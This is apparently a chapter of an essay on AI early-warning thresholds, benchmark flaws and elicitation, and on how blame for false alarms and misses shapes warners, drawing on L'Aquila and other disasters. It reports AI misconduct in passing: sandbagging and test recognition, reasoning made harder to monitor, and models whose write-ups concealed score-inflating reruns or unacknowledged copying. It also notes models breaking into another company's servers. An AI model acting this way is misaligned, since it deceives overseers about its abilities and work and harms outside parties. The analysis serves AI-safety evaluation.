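Analysts can avoid this problem by setting the rule in advance. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the threshold if progress is at least twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

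The rule allows this dispute because it does not specify how sure Anthropic must be. If the errors in METR's estimate of 1.9 roughly follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Whether the company has crossed the line then depends on whether a crossing must be proven or only be impossible to rule out. A complete rule would also name the data, the baseline period and the probability that triggers a response, but even a complete rule can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

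Watching several series at once shortens the delay. If four equally noisy measures all sped up together and their errors were independent, averaging them would halve the noise. The CUSUM would detect the change in about 10 months instead of 25, without raising the false alarm rate. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, detection would take about 17 months. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures are probably closer to the correlated case, since they cover many of the same models and similar skills.

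Records of actual work would be more independent evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons (the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time) were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so a constant gap would be compatible with rapid acceleration. But between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, it will be good evidence that the benchmarks overstate the speed-up in useful work.

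Every quarter, institutes could also publish the probability that the rate has changed, with separate figures for a one-off jump and a lasting speed-up. In the invented example, a company could then have run extra tests in the second quarter, when the probability was 28%, tightened its security in the fourth, when it was 54%, and taken its most expensive precautions only in the eighth, when it was 95%.

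## Test results that mislead about what AI can do

Trends such as METR's depend on test scores. A score that overstates what a model can do may cause a false alarm, and one that understates it may cause a missed warning.

An error that adds ten points to every model's score does little harm, because testers can raise the threshold by ten points. Errors that affect some models more than others are worse because they make the scores of harmless and dangerous models overlap more, which lowers d′.

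### Answers in the training data

Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI worried that contamination had affected ExploitBench, the benchmark of known software flaws on which Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for that benchmark and for the newer version, built from flaws from June to August 2026.

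| Model | Original ExploitBench | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the predecessor) | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But anyone who relied on the original benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well either model handled unfamiliar flaws. They would also have underestimated Astra's advance over Sol. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original flaws but seven times as high on the newer ones.

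Testers can reduce contamination by keeping questions secret. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, reports record scores only for puzzles it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Secrecy is harder to guarantee when a developer pays for the test. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

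### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath also had a scoring problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others that June, so the errors had affected 42% of the original 350.

The errors had mostly made models look less capable than they were. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the audit, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. That looks more like a shift in every score than a loss of d′. But as with METR's revised tasks, an analyst who compared a May score with a July score could mistake the correction for progress.

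In Todd's comparison of forecasts, AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, against a prediction of 32%. The correction may have inflated that score, but even if no model could have earned credit for any of the faulty problems, it would fall only to about 55%, still far above the prediction.

Flaws in benchmarks are common. The Decoder describes a study of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that nearly all had flaws in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistics. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

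### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, tests on weaker models would give no warning.

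Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it gets all ten right. If errors at each step are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
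| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Some tests give credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. On such a test, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy per step seems to make little progress, but going from 90% to 95% raises its score by 25 points. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some sudden jumps in scores became smooth rises when they gave partial credit. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the apparent "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, occurred under two ways of scoring.

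Researchers now widely accept that the way a test is scored can create an apparent jump in ability, but they still disagree about how many jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until they became good enough at predicting text in general, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

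The all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to someone watching for danger. A ten-step break-in fails if any step fails, so a model whose success rate on the whole break-in rises from 35% to 60% has become much more dangerous, even if its skill at each step improved smoothly. An alarm about that model would be justified, but a claim that AI progress had suddenly sped up would be a false alarm. Testers who also record the accuracy of each step can anticipate the rise.

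If a model notices every error and gets one more try at each step, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%. Better software around a model can therefore sharply raise its success rate without any change to the model.

### Two scores for the same model

Tests understate a model's abilities when they fail to bring them out, a problem called weak elicitation. A model may score badly because it has poor instructions, lacks a tool or has no record of what it has already tried.

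The same models have received very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than a typical person who completed it. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every company's models the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and, in longer games, its oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it.

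Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further that July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

| Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
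| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adapted to OpenAI's models | Unpublished | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted to OpenAI's models | Unpublished | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 100% for GPT-6.2, which was released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize on that model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Schema score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran games on which the model had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

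Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra listed its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although a footnote disclosed that Astra had used different settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the prominence of the higher score. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

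### Which score a warning system should use

The games are harmless, but people who test models for hacking or biological weapons face the same choice of setup. To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level, they should use the highest score that a determined user could realistically get, because criminals have no reason to use a neutral interface. In July, an institute that relied on the official score of 7.8% would have judged GPT-5.6 Sol almost incapable of playing these games, though with the right software it could already score above 90% on the public ones.

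Anyone judging whether progress has sped up needs a test setup that stays the same. The standard setup is also more informative for now, because GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are nearly tied on the adapted setup but more than seven points apart on the standard one. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize argues that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is true only if the standard setup handicaps every company's models about equally, and one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

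ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the setup used for each. An institute could do the same, checking the higher score against its danger threshold and using the standard score to track progress over time.

### Small budgets and too few attempts

Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too soon. FrontierMath allows a model one million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) for each problem, and a model that hasn't answered by then gets no credit. This limit saves money, but the results can't show what the model would do with ten times as many tokens.

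Tests can also understate what a model can do by allowing too few attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code, OpenAI found that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If a model can carry out an attack an average of once in 50 tries, testers who try 20 times will see no success about two times out of three, but attackers who try 200 times have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

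But a low score doesn't always mean the testers held the model back. R&D World describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents attempted research projects. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer rejected the work. Another, running GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed thought weak software might explain a failure. When the team repeated one experiment with different software and a stronger version of Sol, nearly every kind of failure happened again.

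### Can AI invent a training method?

An Epoch AI test from October 2026 combined several of these problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving an AI after its initial training. The aim was to match SDPO, a method people had recently published in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

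On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The models' own write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from lucky results, and their records show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Keeping the best of five runs of a useless method raises the result by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations of random variation between runs, and keeping the best of 20 raises it by about 1.9.

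Keeping the best of several attempts is reasonable on a test like SRE-Bench, where a solution either works or doesn't, but it is misleading when the attempts differ only by luck.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training came out before Epoch AI finished its report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Anyone who took that score as evidence of invention would have raised a false alarm. But even models that knew the method did not match the original result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

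The test covered only one invention, and the models might have done more with a larger budget. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the exercise. To prevent contamination, each repeat will need a paper that the latest models haven't seen. Papers differ in difficulty, so changing them will make the trend harder to interpret.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues reported that models are increasingly able to recognise tests, and Mowshowitz warns of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but when OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring, it found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

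If a dangerous model recognises a test and deliberately gets the same score as a harmless one, no threshold on that score can separate them. This causes misses and also lowers d′, which measures how well the score distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. The drop in d′ is unusually large because the models most able to recognise a test may be the ones that testers most need to measure.

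### How testers correct for these errors

The simplest correction is a safety margin, like the one Google leaves below its critical capability levels. Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. A margin moves the threshold without changing d′, the measure of how well a test separates dangerous models from safe ones.

Better elicitation can raise d′. One method is fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model further on similar tasks so that it uses abilities it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a test has a d′ of 3 when testers bring out everything a model can do, but weak testing lowers the scores of half the dangerous models by two standard deviations and leaves every other score unchanged.

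| Testing | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with no margin | 1.5 | 62% | 7% |
| Weak, with a margin of 1.6 | −0.1 | 93% | 54% |
| Strong, with no margin | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

The margin catches as many dangerous models as strong testing does, but with about eight times as many false alarms. Choosing its width is also hard. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are 30 points apart, while GPT-6 Astra's were 80 points apart when ARC Prize set it to reason only briefly. Too much fine-tuning can also be a problem because it can teach a model something new. If that raises harmless models' scores as much as dangerous ones', it has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

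Repeated runs raise d′ by averaging out luck. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which cuts the random variation in the average score to a quarter of that in a single run. If luck accounted for half of the variance in single-run scores, 16 runs would raise a d′ of 1.5 to about 2.1. More runs would add very little, and they would not remove errors from contamination or a wrong answer key, which affect every run.

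Human baselines help testers interpret scores and so set the threshold. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launching ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so even GPT-6 Astra's lower score of 62.7% is probably better than an average person's. Baselines can also raise d′ by exposing faulty questions. For an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved.

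A baseline on a narrow test is weak evidence about a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and the best two scored 65% on average. They think benchmark scores overstate practical ability partly because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and partly because companies sometimes train models to do well on them.

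Having outsiders rerun tests raises d′ (how well monitoring distinguishes real warning signs from noise) if it catches errors that affect some companies' scores more than others'. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in test settings. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) examines how scores depend on details such as the order of the answer options and whether the instructions come before or after the question.

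Developers' reported scores often agree with outside results. Epoch AI's own scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large differed from the developers' claims by less than three points, which could easily be chance. But outsiders who reuse a developer's questions and answer key will also reproduce any contamination or scoring errors. They are more likely to find those problems if they write new questions and choose their own setup.

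## Who is blamed for a false alarm and who for a miss

Better tests improve the evidence, but someone still has to decide whether to raise the alarm. That person may face much harsher blame for one kind of error than for the other, regardless of how much harm each does to the public.

To see the effect, replace the public's costs in the optimal-threshold formula with the warner's own. Let f be the personal penalty for a false alarm and m the personal penalty for a miss. A self-interested warner will raise the alarm if:

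likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (f / m)

This gives the best threshold for society only if f/m equals F/M, where F and M are the harm to the public from a false alarm and from a miss. The table uses the earlier example, in which 2% of occasions involve real danger, d′ is 1.5 and a miss harms the public 100 times as much as a false alarm.

| How much worse a miss is for the warner | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Harm to the public per 1,000 occasions |
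|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.81 | 38% | 4% | 1,278 units |
| 100 times, as for the public | 0.27 | 89% | 39% | 604 units |
| 1,000 times | −1.26 | 99.7% | 90% | 884 units |

The warner in the first row still fears a miss ten times as much as a false alarm, yet misses most real dangers. The warner in the last row does less harm than the first, but only slightly less than the 980 units that a constant alarm would do. Most warners also care about the public, which moves their thresholds back towards 0.27.

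Only the ratio of the penalties matters in the formula, so doubling both would have no effect. If a miss harms society 100 times as much as a false alarm, and a miss ends the career of the person responsible, a false alarm should bring no more than mild embarrassment.

### Forecasting too much rain

Commercial weather forecasters have long overstated the chance of rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the American statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People who get soaked without an umbrella blame the forecaster, while those who carry one on a dry day hardly notice the mistake. An executive at the Weather Channel told Silver that the channel would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased. Forecasts from the government's National Weather Service, which doesn't compete for viewers,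 were well calibrated.

This bias distorts the forecast probability, so it also misleads people who set their own thresholds. Someone who takes precautions at 10% would act on the channel's forecast of 20%, although the real chance was 5%.

### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Criminal courts can punish errors far more severely than television viewers can. From October 2008, small tremors repeatedly shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed residents by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports Giuliani as saying that on March 30, 2009, officials cited him for *procurato allarme*, the offence of causing public alarm, and forbade him to make public statements.

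That afternoon, a magnitude 4.1 shock hit the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, arranged for leading scientists to meet there the next day. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes a telephone call in which Bertolaso described the meeting as "more of a media move" and said the aim was to reassure people.

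The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Enzo Boschi, who ran the national geophysics institute, added that they could not completely rule out a repeat of the earthquake that devastated L'Aquila in 1703. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave the public a more comforting message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local one. Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy.

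On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, grew up in a family that went outside after every night-time tremor. That night, swayed by the official assurances, he persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their apartment. Both died when the building collapsed.

Hall cites a study of three other Italian earthquake zones, which found that a medium-sized shock in a swarm came before a major earthquake about 2% of the time. Evacuating after every such shock would therefore have been a false alarm about 98% of the time. But instead of evacuating the city or telling people to relax, officials could have said that the danger was low but higher than usual, and advised people in weak buildings to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

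### What the defendants were charged with

The L'Aquila prosecutors charged six scientists and De Bernardinis with being negligent, careless and unskilful in assessing the risk and informing the public. More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that the defendants had been charged with failing to predict an earthquake. But Scotti stresses in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that the charges did not concern a missed prediction, a missed warning or the lack of an evacuation order.

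On October 22, 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of multiple manslaughter and causing bodily harm, both through negligence. He sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. The judgment also used the term *cooperazione colposa*, which Imperiale and Vanclay translate as "conspiracy", though it literally means "negligent cooperation" and does not imply a plot. Billi considered the victims individually and did not hold the defendants liable for those who would have stayed indoors anyway.

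The case therefore concerned a false reassurance, which the usual table of four outcomes does not distinguish from silence. The reassurance persuaded Vittorini to give up his family's old habit of going outside, which he would have kept if nothing had been said.

An appeal court cleared the six scientists on November 10, 2014, and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions on November 20, 2015. It held that the scientists' only task was to give sound scientific advice, while the civil protection department was responsible for what it told the public.

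Imperiale and Vanclay, who are less forgiving, think the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian rules did not define a proper risk assessment, and they accuse some of the scientists of sycophancy. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey, quoted in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, thought the outcome was appropriate but that seismologists should take more responsibility for how others use their forecasts.

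### After the verdict

The day after the convictions, four of Italy's top disaster experts resigned, according to AP's *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012). Someone who faces severe penalties for both errors can avoid them by refusing to do the job, an option the formula leaves out, and the public then loses the detector. Boschi had told Hall before the trial that he no longer gave journalists his opinion.

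Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that Boschi's lawyer predicted experts would now "cry wolf when in doubt". Three months later, on January 31, 2013, civil protection officials warned mayors in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany, that strong tremors might follow a week of small ones. One mayor tweeted that residents should "sleep away from home" and evacuated a historic town centre. Thousands of people went into the streets, but no earthquake came.

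In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, the head of civil protection calls the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman says that if the risk lay anywhere between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40% to protect themselves. The department was also protecting itself. A barganews timeline (2013) records that civil protection authorities stressed afterwards that the mayors had decided to evacuate.

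One false alarm is weak evidence that the trial changed how scientists behave. Garfagnana had a very similar one in January 1985, long before the trial. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana* (2013) recalls that people then accused civil protection of *procurato allarme*, the offence that officials later raised against Giuliani. People responsible for warnings in Italy could thus face legal trouble for a false alarm as well as for a miss.

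### Two volcanoes

Needless evacuations can also make officials hesitate. In 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to emit steam and ash. In August the authorities ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and many stayed away for months. No magma reached the surface, and the eruption killed nobody. In a bitter public quarrel between two prominent French scientists, Claude Allègre defended the evacuation and Haroun Tazieff insisted there was no serious danger. Tazieff was right about the outcome, but he lost his post at the Paris institute that Allègre ran.

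Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, had shown signs of unrest for about a year when it erupted on November 13, 1985. A month earlier, scientists had released a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero, and critics called it alarmist. The eruption melted part of the volcano's ice cap, causing mudflows that took more than two hours to reach Armero. Most residents were still there, and about 23,000 people died in the disaster. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

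An official who orders an evacuation must justify the disruption immediately, while one who waits will probably have nothing to justify. Other pressures mattered in Colombia, where guerrillas had seized the Palace of Justice in the capital a week before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz.

Ardid and colleagues write that the evacuation at La Soufrière was later judged justified, while the failure at Ruiz brought lasting criticism. (They place La Soufrière on Saint Vincent, which has another volcano of the same name, and date the Ruiz disaster to 1975.) If they are right about these judgements, the blame eventually matched the harm, but too late to influence the officials in Colombia.

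### Experiments on the fear of looking alarmist

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants in total. The table gives average answers from four of these studies.

| Participants | What they rated | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 397 Americans | Willingness to warn of a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions | 4.56 out of 7 publicly, 5.25 anonymously |
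| 539 Americans | Willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about a storm | 3.67 for a 1% chance of 100 million deaths, 3.24 for a 99% chance of 1 million |
| 498 elected US local policymakers | Whether to sign a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue (a higher score apparently means more willing to sign) | 3.87 out of 5 for a 1% chance of losing $100 million, 4.14 for a 99% chance of losing $1 million |
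| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism for warning of a risk from AI | 3.56 for an unlikely but severe risk, 2.96 for a likely but moderate one |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. The policymakers' answers differed by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and on average they leaned towards signing in both cases. The AI researchers' answers differed by 0.6 points, but the question was about worry, so the result doesn't show that any of them would stay silent.

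The last three comparisons also changed two things at once. The unlikely storm was a hundred times as deadly as the likely one, so people may have wanted anonymity partly because the claim was more dramatic and partly because it would probably not come true. In a repeat of the storm study, 381 people in China were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or not.

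The remaining studies help explain the reluctance. People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, and a simulation showed how one bold warner could set off a cascade of warnings. They were also more willing when the evidence was objective, such as an asteroid that anyone could see.

Their fear of blame was realistic. Even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the danger did not materialise, although the warner had the same information in both cases. Participants trusted a mistaken warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing.

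All of these situations were imaginary. Real penalties may be far larger, but someone who believes millions of lives are at stake may also feel a far stronger sense of duty.

### Who pays for errors about AI

An AI company that raises a false alarm about its own model suffers much of the harm itself, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic suggests that this can weigh heavily on staff. In the AI-race model, the fear of falling behind raises both labs' thresholds. A miss, by contrast, can hurt mainly outsiders, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, those of Hugging Face, in July 2026. But companies also have reasons to raise alarms, since a serious incident could bring liability or new laws, and Serazio argues that alarms help to sell AI.

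Outside evaluators have no product of their own for a false alarm to delay, but they rely on companies for access and evidence, which companies often restrict. Companies could use this control to punish an unwelcome alarm, though that is not evidence that any company has done so. An evaluator that wrongly declares a model safe risks its reputation for competence, which is its main asset.

Governments can face pressure both to raise alarms and to avoid them. Ridge recalled colleagues pushing for higher terrorism alerts, while in 2026 the White House rebuked reporters for publicising a threat memo. With AI, voters can see the burden of a rule a government adopts but may never learn of a danger it decided not to investigate.

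Independent researchers risk ridicule for a false alarm, but hardly anyone will blame a particular researcher for staying silent about a real danger. In the formula, m is then close to zero, so self-interest alone would keep them silent whatever the evidence. Jones sees the opposite incentive, since people who raise alarms about AI get attention and lose little when they are wrong. Both may be true of different people, because a researcher whose standing depends on sceptical colleagues has more to lose from a false alarm than one with a large and worried audience.

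### Changing the penalties

Caviola and colleagues recommend letting experts warn anonymously, through an institution that publishes their evidence and qualifications but not their names. This reduces f, the penalty for a false alarm. If f falls to zero while warners can still suffer for a miss, then under the formula a self-interested warner should raise the alarm every time. Anonymity also prevents listeners from checking a warner's track record or motives. The institution could give each expert a permanent pseudonym and publish its track record. In a small AI company, though, colleagues might easily guess who had leaked a result that only five people knew.

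Legal protection lets people warn under their own names. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) generally supported protecting whistleblowers, and several thought that regulations should require it instead of leaving it to companies. Several others doubted that it would work, because employers in other industries had retaliated despite such protections. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bars developers from punishing safety staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger, even if the alarm proves false. But the law can't guarantee anyone another job in the industry, which Coxon gave up when he resigned.

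Fixing thresholds in advance moves some of the blame from the person who raises the alarm to the people who wrote the rule. Ardid and colleagues describe earthquake warning systems that accept more false alerts to keep the chance of a miss below a limit set by policy. An operator who follows such a rule has a good defence after a false alarm. Pressure can still affect how people interpret the rule or whether they keep it. DHS broke its own rule for terrorism alerts in 2005, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

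Another remedy is to separate the people who assess a danger from those who must bear the burden of the response. The Italian Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it held the scientists responsible for their advice and officials responsible for the public message. However, this separation can leave some duties unassigned. At L'Aquila, the scientists knew that many buildings were weak, and officials wanted to calm people, but nobody took charge of telling residents what to do after a strong tremor. An AI company that separates the two jobs should also name someone to correct public statements that misrepresent the assessment.

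In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?*, Katja Grace proposes judging warners over many forecasts, which would reduce the penalty for any single false alarm. But someone who correctly gives each of 50 independent dangers a 2% chance still has a 36% chance of seeing none of them happen. For rare disasters, reviewers should also judge the warner's reasoning, using the evidence and probability recorded before the outcome was known. They could do this most fairly without knowing the outcome themselves, since that knowledge sways even judges and lawyers.

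## Why a warning that is heeded can look unnecessary

If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, observers see a warning and no harm, just as they would after a false alarm. The usual table of four outcomes leaves out this fifth case, a warning that prevented harm, because it doesn't account for warnings changing what happens.

| Case | Was the danger real? | What people see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
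| Hit, but the harm happens anyway | Yes | A warning, then harm |
| Hit, and people prevent the harm | Yes | A warning and no harm |
| False alarm | No | A warning and no harm |
| Miss | Yes | No warning, then harm |
| Correct rejection | No | No warning and no harm |

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 warnings, 40 of them about real dangers, and precautions prevent the harm nine times out of ten. Harm follows only four warnings, so the false alarm ratio seems to be 96% when it is 60%. If people then decide the warnings are worthless and stop responding, harm will follow 40 of the next 100, and the forecaster will seem more accurate than before.

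Many people call this the prevention paradox, but the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981 for a different idea, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it. Rose estimated that when Britain introduced mass immunisation against diphtheria, doctors had to immunise about 600 children to save one life. Statisticians could count the lives saved, even though no family could tell whether its own child was one of them. In the newer sense of the term, people doubt whether the measure had any benefit.

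### The boy who scared off the wolf

Someone who raises a false alarm can also claim that the warning prevented the harm. A boy who called when there was no wolf could tell the villagers that their shouting had scared it away. If they accept this, the absence of a wolf can never count as evidence against him.

The villagers could check the boy's story in several ways. They could find out what happened to a similar flock nearby that nobody protected, or test whether wolves really run from shouting. They could ask whether the boy had said beforehand what would happen if nobody came, since their coming doesn't prove such a forecast wrong. They could also look at the tracks to see whether the wolf left before or after they arrived.

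Villagers usually learn the most about whether a wolf was nearby from what happens to an unprotected flock. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a wolf was nearby, that a wolf attacks an unprotected flock 80% of the time, and that responding to the warning cuts this to 8%. If a protected flock survives the night, the chance that there was a wolf falls only to about 48%. If an unprotected flock survives, it falls to about 17%. OpenAI's eventual release of the full GPT-2 was informative for the same reason, because the company was no longer withholding the version it had worried about.

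### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would treat 2000 as 1900. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When January 1, 2000 passed without a disaster, many people decided the experts had exaggerated or lied.

The year 2000 bug was clearly real, because anyone could set a test computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. Some unfixed errors also did harm. A few days before the new year, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped working. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them got wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

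The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on fixing the Y2K bug was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet they fared about as well. So did many small businesses that had done nothing.

Those countries had some protection. Some relied less on computers, and they bought much of their software from international companies that had already corrected it. This weakens Quiggin's comparison but doesn't invalidate it, because predictions of widespread failure had included the countries and businesses that prepared least. The warning was probably right about large, old systems such as those that run banks and pay benefits. In many other places, people could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

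### A world without the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and they later tightened the limits.

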